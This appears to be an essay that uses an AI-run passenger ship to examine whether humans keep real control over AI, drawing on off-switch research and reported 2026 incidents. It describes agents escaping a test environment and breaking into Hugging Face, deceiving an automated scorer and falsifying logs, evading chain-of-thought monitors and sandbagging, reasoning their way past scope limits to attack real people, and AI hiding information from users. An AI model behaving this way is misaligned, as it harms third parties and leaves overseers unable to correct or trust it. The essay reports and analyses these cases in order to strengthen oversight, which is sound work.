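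One reason a loyal AI might hide information is to convey something that only it knows. Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but has no way to tell her. It hides the rest, so she picks a version that works. On the ship, a navigator might similarly remove poisonous planets from the list before the passengers choose. This reason disappears if the AI can tell people everything it knows, but Emmons and colleagues point out that in practice explanations take time and people may not understand them.

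An AI may also interfere with what people see in order to learn what they want. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant disguises one as a machine built for graphics chips so that her choice will reveal which kind she prefers, because it will have to choose for her later. A ship could likewise show its passengers a warm planet and a cold one when both were cold. Letting the AI send more messages doesn't remove this reason to interfere, since only the passengers know what they want, but letting both sides talk freely does.

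The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary would tell her which is better, and a long manual would also tell her by how much. In the model, she is more likely to choose wrongly when the options look close in value. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, and at one value of the error rate she gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she gets about 3.86, because she sometimes compares 1 with 0 and makes more mistakes when she does. She therefore does slightly better when the AI tells her less.

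Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, in which the human sees one half of each product's value and the AI may know the other half. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, effectively choosing for her. Hiding products hurt a more rational human more, since she could have used the information. When the AI had no private information, hiding anything made the outcome worse, and the more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding. The simulated humans followed a formula, but the pattern is worrying for passengers who know far less than the AI running their ship.

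Another of their theorems is somewhat reassuring. Every such game has an optimal solution in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. For example, if the user knows that the assistant always hides exactly the incompatible versions of CUDA, she can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

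The theorem guarantees only that such a solution exists, and the human may have to carry out her part of it perfectly, sometimes by using an odd code. In the example with the two computers, she could reveal her preference through an otherwise pointless choice between two similar machines, but no ordinary user would think of that. The solution also doesn't help with the third reason, which depends on her making mistakes.

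Above all, the human has to know the AI's policy, or at least have sound expectations about it. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Passengers who think a censored list of planets is complete can't form accurate beliefs, and neither can figureheads who think a disconnected wheel steers the ship.

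### From one decision to a voyage

The models share several assumptions, and a voyage strains nearly all of them.

In the off-switch models, the human and the AI share the same payoff. A loyal ship meets this condition by definition, but only if its passengers all have the same wishes, and 3.4 billion people don't. The payoff also depends on what happens, not on who decided it, so the models leave out the preference of a passenger who values control for its own sake, as Nyholm thinks many people reasonably do. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so maximising it could still leave them worse off. The ship also has many machines aboard. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several AI agents and obtains deference only for particular beliefs about the game and the human's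 rationality.

Both sides are also supposed to know the rules of the game. Shipowners might know them, if someone has honestly explained to them how the ship works. Figureheads mistakenly think their orders count, so they are wrong about the most basic rule.

The main results also assume a rational human, but a passenger who has just woken from a century of stasis may not reason well. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants, and even then it may disable the switch.

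In the off-switch models, asking causes no loss and there is only one decision to make, though Emmons and colleagues allow many decisions over time. On the ship, asking means waking people, briefing them and perhaps putting them back into stasis, which is known to kill. In the detour example, a ship that is 90 per cent sure should ask only if the total loss from asking is less than 4, and a ship that is 99 per cent sure only if it is less than 0.4. A ship that kept learning about its passengers might therefore consult them less each century, even if its loyalty did not change.

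*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns the single decision into a long series. At each step the AI either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it, and she can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that under certain conditions the AI can't gain by acting alone more often if doing so harms the human. These conditions include that the two sides' incentives line up in a particular way and that asking is a burden to the AI. They treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet and don't expect them to hold naturally.

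One test of the idea used a grid with patches of lava. When the simulated human intervened, she picked at random among moves that avoided the lava, without knowing where the AI was going. The AI still learned to ask near the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without entering any lava. Passengers may therefore be worth consulting even if they can't navigate, provided they can recognise a deadly option. In a more realistic test, the method reduced safety violations in tasks that used software tools, but the human was again simulated, this time by a language model.

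### A warning that nobody would heed

Even a ship that knows of a danger may have no reason to mention it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The floor operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, so she expects to gain 49 on average and would tell the robot to go ahead if it asked.

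Asking the operator costs 100. The robot shares her goals and knows about the danger, but it expects her to trust it whatever it does, so asking would change nothing. It stays silent to save the 100, and the stack comes down. She can intervene only if the robot asks, and even then she would have stopped it only if she already put the chance of a hazard above about 34 per cent.

The remedy is for the robot and the operator to both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then treats a question as a warning and stops the retrieval. Constant requests for approval are therefore a poor safeguard, because the operator can't tell from them whether the robot has found a hazard.

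Over repeated rounds, the operator could learn from experience. In Tong's example, nine out of ten hazardous retrievals end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a safe one, so she would soon notice the danger. Such accidents are tolerable in a warehouse, but a ship may not survive hitting an asteroid. The robot could instead ask even though it expects the operator to ignore it the first time, so that she listens from then on. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the harm avoided is large enough compared with the burden of asking. The best mix of warnings and experience over many rounds is still an open problem.

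### Making the ship wait regardless

If loyalty doesn't guarantee consultation, designers could require it separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The goals are weighted so that no amount of usefulness can justify acting alone. In a single decision, this AI waits even if the human knows nothing useful.

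When the assistant in the File Deletion Game couldn't tell the user what kind of code it had, always waiting scored 1, against 7/4 for sometimes acting alone. If it can tell her before waiting, she can get all four cases right, and the payoff rises to 2. A ship that can explain itself well may therefore lose little by always letting its passengers decide. It would lose more if its explanations were slow or hard to follow, or if danger arrived before anyone could answer.

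Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. An AI can always wait for its overseer's decision and still leave people worse off, or it can benefit them while ignoring the off switch. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume a vigilant overseer who switches the AI off whenever the evidence favours doing so, which sleeping passengers can't do. With everyone asleep, a ship required to wait for its overseer would have to halt, count silence as permission, or wake somebody, and only waking somebody would give the passengers a say.

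## How passengers can be kept from knowing their real role

A passenger woken to make a decision will lack many facts about the ship. She may not know how the reactor works, who the captain is, or why the course changed forty years ago. She may also misunderstand her own role, believing that her answer settles the matter when the machines have already settled it. This misunderstanding damages her control more than her ignorance of the ship does.

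A passenger who knows she is missing facts can demand the reactor's records, get a second opinion, or refuse to approve anything until somebody explains it. She has no reason to do any of this if she believes she is in command. She has the title and the wheel, and the crew acknowledges her orders, so she would wonder why another passenger was campaigning for human control of the ship. Her mistake about her role also keeps her ignorant of the ship, since she never presses for the facts.

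Passengers are unlikely to try to gain control of the ship while they believe they already have it, so the truth can be useful even to people who can't yet act on it. Learning the truth doesn't itself give them control. A passenger who discovers that he is cargo, behind a locked door, still can't steer, and he may just be more miserable.

### Why experience may not correct the mistake

A passenger who is only a figurehead might never notice that she has no control if her orders are mostly sensible. Suppose the machines would have done 95 per cent of what she asks anyway, and she starts out thinking it equally likely that the ship's wheel works or is disconnected.

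Suppose a passenger starts out thinking her ship's wheel is as likely to work as not. If it works, all her orders succeed. If it doesn't, each order still has a 95 per cent chance of seeming to succeed, so the chance that her first twenty all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. After twenty apparent successes, she should therefore put the chance that the wheel works at 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 74 per cent. After fifty, she should put it at 93 per cent. More than a third of passengers whose wheels don't work would get through twenty orders without seeing a failure, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that their wheels probably work.

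If the machines also control the dials, the dials never show an order failing. A passenger who reasoned carefully would then learn nothing from giving orders and would stay at even odds on whether she controlled the ship, while one who trusted the dials would become more certain of her control with every order.

The failures come in the other 5 per cent of cases, where she wants something the machines would not have done. Control matters only in those cases, and the first of them may be an emergency.

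### Two ships on film

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), people have lived for seven hundred years aboard a space liner, the *Axiom*, waiting for Earth to become habitable again. The captain's main duty is the morning announcements. An autopilot named Auto steers the ship under a secret order, sent by a company chief centuries earlier, to keep control and never return to Earth. When a probe brings back a living plant, the sign that people can go home, the captain decides to return, but Auto refuses. The captain demands a reason, and Auto shows him the recorded order, then tries to destroy the plant and confines him to his quarters.

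The captain wins in the end by switching Auto to manual, with a switch that was on the bridge the whole time. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, he had causal power but lacked the epistemic access to know that he needed it. He hadn't learned this in his years of service because, until the plant turned up, he had never wanted anything that Auto would refuse.

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Bowman and Poole are flying to Jupiter with three colleagues in hibernation and a computer, HAL 9000, that runs the ship. Officials on Earth have hidden the mission's purpose from the two men, but HAL knows they are following up a signal from an alien object on the Moon. When HAL reports a fault that a twin computer on Earth cannot confirm, Bowman and Poole go somewhere it can't hear them and agree to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole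 and the sleepers and shuts Bowman out of the ship, but he gets back in and disconnects it.

Bowman and Poole know very little about their mission and are partly wrong about their role, since Bowman still expects HAL to obey when he orders it to open the doors. But they believe they are supervising a machine that might fail. They have an outside check on it, and within hours of the first bad sign they plan how to disconnect it. The *Axiom*'s captain has no such plan because he doesn't know he needs one. In both films, the machine keeps the secret on human orders.

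### How easily people feel in charge

People can believe they control things they don't, an effect Ellen Langer named in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets at a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were handed, which made no difference to their chance of winning. When Langer later asked what they would sell for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96.

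People might also ask a high price for a ticket they picked themselves because they fear regretting the sale if it wins, so the price alone doesn't show that they believe in their own control. A later study is closer to the case of a ship's wheel that steers nothing. In *Trading on Illusions* (2003), Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues showed 107 traders from London investment banks a moving chart and told them that certain keys might affect it, though the keys did nothing. Traders who believed they had more control over the chart tended to earn less in their real jobs and get worse ratings from their managers. The link with performance is only a correlation, but the study shows that experienced professionals can believe they are controlling something they have no effect on.

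The illusion of control doesn't appear in every study. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto paid people according to their decisions and let some of them choose the lottery or settle its outcome themselves. They found no illusion of control in people's choices or in their estimates of their chances of winning. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (2011), Francesca Gino and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had mostly tested situations where people had little control, so any error had to be an overestimate. When people had a lot of control, they tended to underestimate it.

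People don't always think they are in charge, but how much control they feel they have seems to be a poor guide to how much they have. A figurehead may feel more powerful than she is, and a shipowner may feel less powerful than he is.

### Two incidents in 2026

Real AI agents have acted for weeks without the right people knowing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

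The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred pages of official emails and text messages.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
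| | 27 June | After an alert, responders link suspicious activity to agents using a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| | 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server. The leaders in charge of incident response are unaware of the board |
| | 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| | 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face |
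| | 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent gets into the portal |
| | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| | 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal |
| | 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| | 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| | About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it |
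| | Later in September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

For several days, Hugging Face knew more about the attack on it than OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had established that an AI agent system was behind the attack and had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it didn't know which model was involved. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it.

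OpenAI had a working off switch throughout. It stopped the tests on 20 July and could have done so on 27 June. Its staff had real control, but they misunderstood what they were overseeing, because they believed the experiment was contained. They closed one hole on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on the 7th, and the agents were back on the internet on the 8th.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 55 days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Its message then sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaving models, along with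 six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. Under that framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

There are decent reasons to withhold details of a security hole until someone fixes it. Still, an agent did the hacking, and a company decided when everyone else would hear about it. Even if every machine on a ship reported honestly to the bridge, the people there could withhold those reports from the rest of the passengers.

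Governments can withhold information too. The blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Australia published 18 recommendations from its review of the incident but kept back the findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has accepted all 18 and plans a law for 2027. Until then, AI companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

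### Access refused for safety

On the sleeping ship, a security agent twice stops the Operator from looking into the hold. The refusal is reasonable on its own, since an agent that reads sensor data has no reason to see the passengers' records. But if every request from below is refused, the passengers' situation can stay secret even if nobody intends it, and only the people or machines who wrote the policy can judge whether it is sound.

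Outside inspectors can face a milder form of this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two people from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account of six days on site. OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope, and it left out how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. It could redact anything non-public, and it limited the inspectors to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property.

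OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they say that nothing important to their conclusions was left out without a note. They stand by their findings but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting inspectors in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. A shipowner's outside inspector would have the same worry if the captain decided whether to let her aboard again.

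Refusals mostly leave passengers ignorant about the ship. A passenger who finds a locked door at least knows it is there and can ask who holds the key. She is worse off if she never tries the door, or if the machines show her a different room and tell her it is the hold.

### Records that nobody reads

A record helps people only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can act on it. In the case shown in the table, one team had seen the message board in May and responders had linked it to the tests in June, but in July the leaders who could have connected these facts still didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen, because the knowledge was split between different parts of the company, much as it would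 be on a ship where the night watch never talks to the day watch.

It seems that reading more of the agents' records would have helped. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products over a set of those records, and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. By then OpenAI knew what it was looking for, but the evidence of danger was in the records, and finding it didn't require better technology for reading minds or machines.

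The board resembles the one in the thought experiment. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to get a passing mark anyway. More than fifty agents were on the board within a few hours of its first message.

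People stayed ignorant of the board mainly because the agents had no reason to tell them and nobody with enough authority was looking. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. They put much more effort into deceiving an automatic scorer, which they thought would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

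### Too much to read

People who do look may have too much to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total nearly a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to read them, and they covered only the agents that had used one message board in one week. OpenAI's search for other incidents, which found the Medicare case almost two months late, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports.

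The sheer volume of a ship's logs can keep passengers ignorant even when nobody intends it. A captain with something to hide could exploit this by giving them every log, which would also make the captain seem open. The passengers would have full access to the records but would still depend on someone else to tell them which pages mattered.

It is less clear that a large volume of information keeps people ignorant of their role. An owner who sees a billion words of logs knows that she hasn't read them. To understand her role, she only needs to find out whether her orders change what the ship does, and she would learn more about that from an unexpected detour or a cancelled project than from the logs.

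### Reasoning that people cannot follow

The Operator's log on the sleeping ship is in plain English that anyone could follow. Real chains of thought are less dependable. They can become unreadable, for example when agents develop their own shorthand. Wijk and colleagues found many messages and passages of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. Even a readable chain of thought can leave out what matters.

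The second problem has become more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of its tests, in which lower "monitorability" means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

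Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide, so they show what it can do but are weak evidence of how often it would hide unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes within ordinary-looking text. It also says Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

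The fewer flags in that last comparison could mean that the model misbehaved less, or that it wrote less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors check what the model does as well as what it writes, which makes the first explanation more likely, and Astra was also better at staying within its limits in other tests. But an empty log is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model has more control over what the log contains.

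By comparison, the Hugging Face agents wrote down their reasoning unusually openly. OpenAI says they were "highly explicit" about attempts to fool the scorer, and investigators relied on that reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. If agents that wrote down less did the same thing, investigators might be unable to tell why they had acted.

Some researchers expect the trend to continue. Fortune (2026) describes experts' concern about the looped transformer, a design Astra uses, in which a model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. This allows more of the work to happen without appearing in words. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning steps at all. They were less concerned that it had made Astra itself harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo,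 a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

People can be kept ignorant even if neither the machine nor its maker intends it. A company may choose a design because it is more efficient and lose readability as a side effect. On a ship, the machines might drop plain English to save time, as people in any trade do when they use jargon.

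### Reports by the party under review

People who can't read everything need summaries, and often the most convenient way to get them is from the machine they are checking. Wijk and colleagues had no practical alternative to giving much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, and they say they had to defer to it substantially.

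In one example, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode never plainly described this as malicious and deceptive. It often adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. The inspectors had no evidence that it was covering for the agent, but they say they can't rule out deliberate deception and might not have detected it.

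The inspectors coped with the weakness by checking samples by hand, and they reported it openly. They also point out that people could never have done the same work in the time available, so the realistic alternative to a flawed summary was hardly any account at all. Passengers would need at least one account that doesn't come from the crew. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, did something similar when it had its own staff confirm the weakness instead of relying only on OpenAI's email.

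Even a careful summary would mislead people if the record behind it were false. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made the log differ from what really happened. All the cases the inspectors found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to alter the stored transcripts afterwards, and the inspectors saw no attempt succeed, though they can't rule it out. Falsifying a record takes intent, but an agent can intend to fool a scorer and mislead people by accident. In Emmons and colleagues' models of observation interference, even a loyal AI might sometimes prefer to leave people less informed.

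### Authority that nobody granted

The sleeping ship's Coordinator deceives the Operators with invented officers. This works because the Operators follow titles and have no quick way to check who holds them. Passengers could be deceived in the same way. If they had never met the captain and machines controlled the loudspeakers, they would have little way to tell whether an announcement "from the captain" was real.

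Authority can also appear without anyone inventing it. On the real message board, one agent that no person had appointed handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents accepted them and passed parts on. Of thirty agents that the inspectors picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have mistaken such requests for instructions, and one researcher suggested that this came from training some agents to cooperate.

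Once a group accepts an authority, others may accept it too. When the inspectors asked another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the malicious code change, it suggested that the first summary might have made the episode sound worse than it was, partly because the agent had the board's approval. The board was a group of other agents, and its approval did not matter to Hugging Face.

The figurehead herself can be the invented authority. If the machines tell everyone that the bridge ordered a course change, the passengers will take their complaints to her, and she may honestly defend a decision she never made. The passengers then misjudge their role much as she misjudges hers, because they think persuading her would change the course.

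### Comfort

People who are content have less reason to ask who is in charge. Most passengers on the *Axiom* spend their days in floating chairs facing screens, and one is amazed to learn that the ship has a swimming pool. The sleepers in the hold have dreams designed to keep them happy. Someone could arrange such comforts to keep people quiet, but a ship that simply looked after its passengers well would have the same effect.

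Some evidence suggests that people's trust can rise even as they feel less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some made by officials and some with AI. When a description stressed how efficient the AI was, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it stressed that people couldn't understand, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions, trust and the sense of control both fell sharply.

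This is mildly encouraging, because even people who read a flattering account of AI noticed the loss of control. But the account told them that an AI was involved, and a figurehead isn't told this. They were also reacting to only a few paragraphs, and people might stop noticing the loss of control after ten years of prompt tax refunds. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", because early benefits can encourage governments to depend on AI before the drawbacks are obvious.

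*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline among people who supervise AI agents at work. As the agents prove useful, their supervisors review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. The evidence comes from a review of earlier research and interviews with 14 experts, so it can't show how common this is. But the same process could make a real shipowner a figurehead without anyone lying to her. She might check every order in the first year and one in ten by the fifth, and by the twentieth sign whatever the captain sends up. Because nobody disconnects the wheel, even an honest crew would have no particular day on which they'd think to tell her.

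## Whether AI systems keep to the instructions they are given

An owner who signs whatever the captain sends her depends on the crew to obey her when she isn't checking. This is normal on an AI-run ship, since a person who checked everything would be doing the crew's job. Researchers can test how far real AI agents can be trusted to follow instructions unchecked by giving an agent a task with limits and then reading what it did.

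An agent can go wrong with its instructions in at least three ways. It can disobey, crossing a limit it knows applies. It can be mistaken about what a limit covers or about its own location, like a crew that empties its tanks in a harbour it took for open sea. It can also follow the words of an order but defeat their purpose, as the Operator did with its sixty-second average. Clearer instructions and more accurate information should prevent the second kind of failure, but they do little about disobedience. An owner can catch literal compliance only by comparing the result with what she wanted.

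### 122 runs in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a hacking exercise on two simulated company networks. Each agent worked alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. AISI found nothing out of bounds in 112 of them. In the other ten, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

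| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

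The five models in the bottom row had no failures in 44 runs, but even if they were all equally reliable, their true failure rate could still be nearly 7 per cent. Each model had only about nine runs, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four.

The conditions made failure more likely than in normal use. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He is probably right that a locked-down network would have prevented it. But such a network would stop a breach whether or not the agent was obedient, and AISI's exercise accidentally showed what agents do without one. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model not testing the limits placed on it.

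It is harder to say whether the agents disobeyed. According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within its limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside its limits.

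The worst run looks at first like a misunderstanding about which targets were allowed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent followed coincidental matches to two software developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent wrote that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real", but still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test.

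### When the agent knows better

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 had simply been confused. If it had, learning the truth should have stopped it. They rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, and then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

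The attacks didn't become rarer, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It often argued, on bad grounds, that real targets were simulated, but it never mistook simulated targets for real ones. Honest confusion would have produced some of both errors. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", though it adds that a model's written reasoning can't settle what drove its actions.

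The failure falls somewhere between disobeying the limit and misjudging what it covers. The model seldom rejected the limit outright, but usually gave a reason why it didn't apply. The Operator on the sleeping ship does much the same when it decides that designing a tower isn't building one. Even if an owner corrects the crew's factual errors, the crew may not change what it does.

Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent rate applies to replays from that point, not to typical use, since only nine of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds.

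XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models learned to behave better through training or noticed that they were being tested. An owner who is asleep has little reason to rely on an agent that behaves well because it suspects a test.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, when its instructions didn't allow one. The test ran in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

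AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on listed systems in the local environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a system outside that list. The instructions were explicit in those runs, although the model may have noticed that its environment was simulated and concluded that nobody would be hurt. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that Astra sometimes defended an attack as harmless or not forbidden.

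Astra often asked permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Unlike the human's decision in the off-switch game, an automated reply is not evidence of what anyone wants, so an agent that asks permission and accepts such a reply has only appeared to defer.

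Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's own finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. In AISI's test, by contrast, Astra did worse than Sol, by more than four to one. Both results can be true because the tests differ. AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a failure it had already seen, and a model can stay within its authorised target in most situations yet fail badly in that one. Neither figure is the rate an owner should expect on her own ship.

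Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation. It might attack only because it thinks the victims are imaginary, in which case the test exaggerates the danger, or it might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Their results support this, since telling Mythos 5 that its target was real didn't make it stop. They found similar results in models from other companies, though only in hacking exercises.

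### A model that its maker held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

A decision to hold back a model shows that the problem was serious enough for a company to give up a launch, though it isn't a measurement and can't be compared with AISI's percentages. It also shows the owner's power working as it should, since people examined the model before launch and refused to release it.

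TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November, about two weeks before AISI published its results, and that the public version has stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the tested version broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours. AISI had told it to break in, so the test measured skill but not obedience. Obedience matters more when a model can work alone for fifteen hours, because its owner may see nothing until it has finished.

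### Ordinary work

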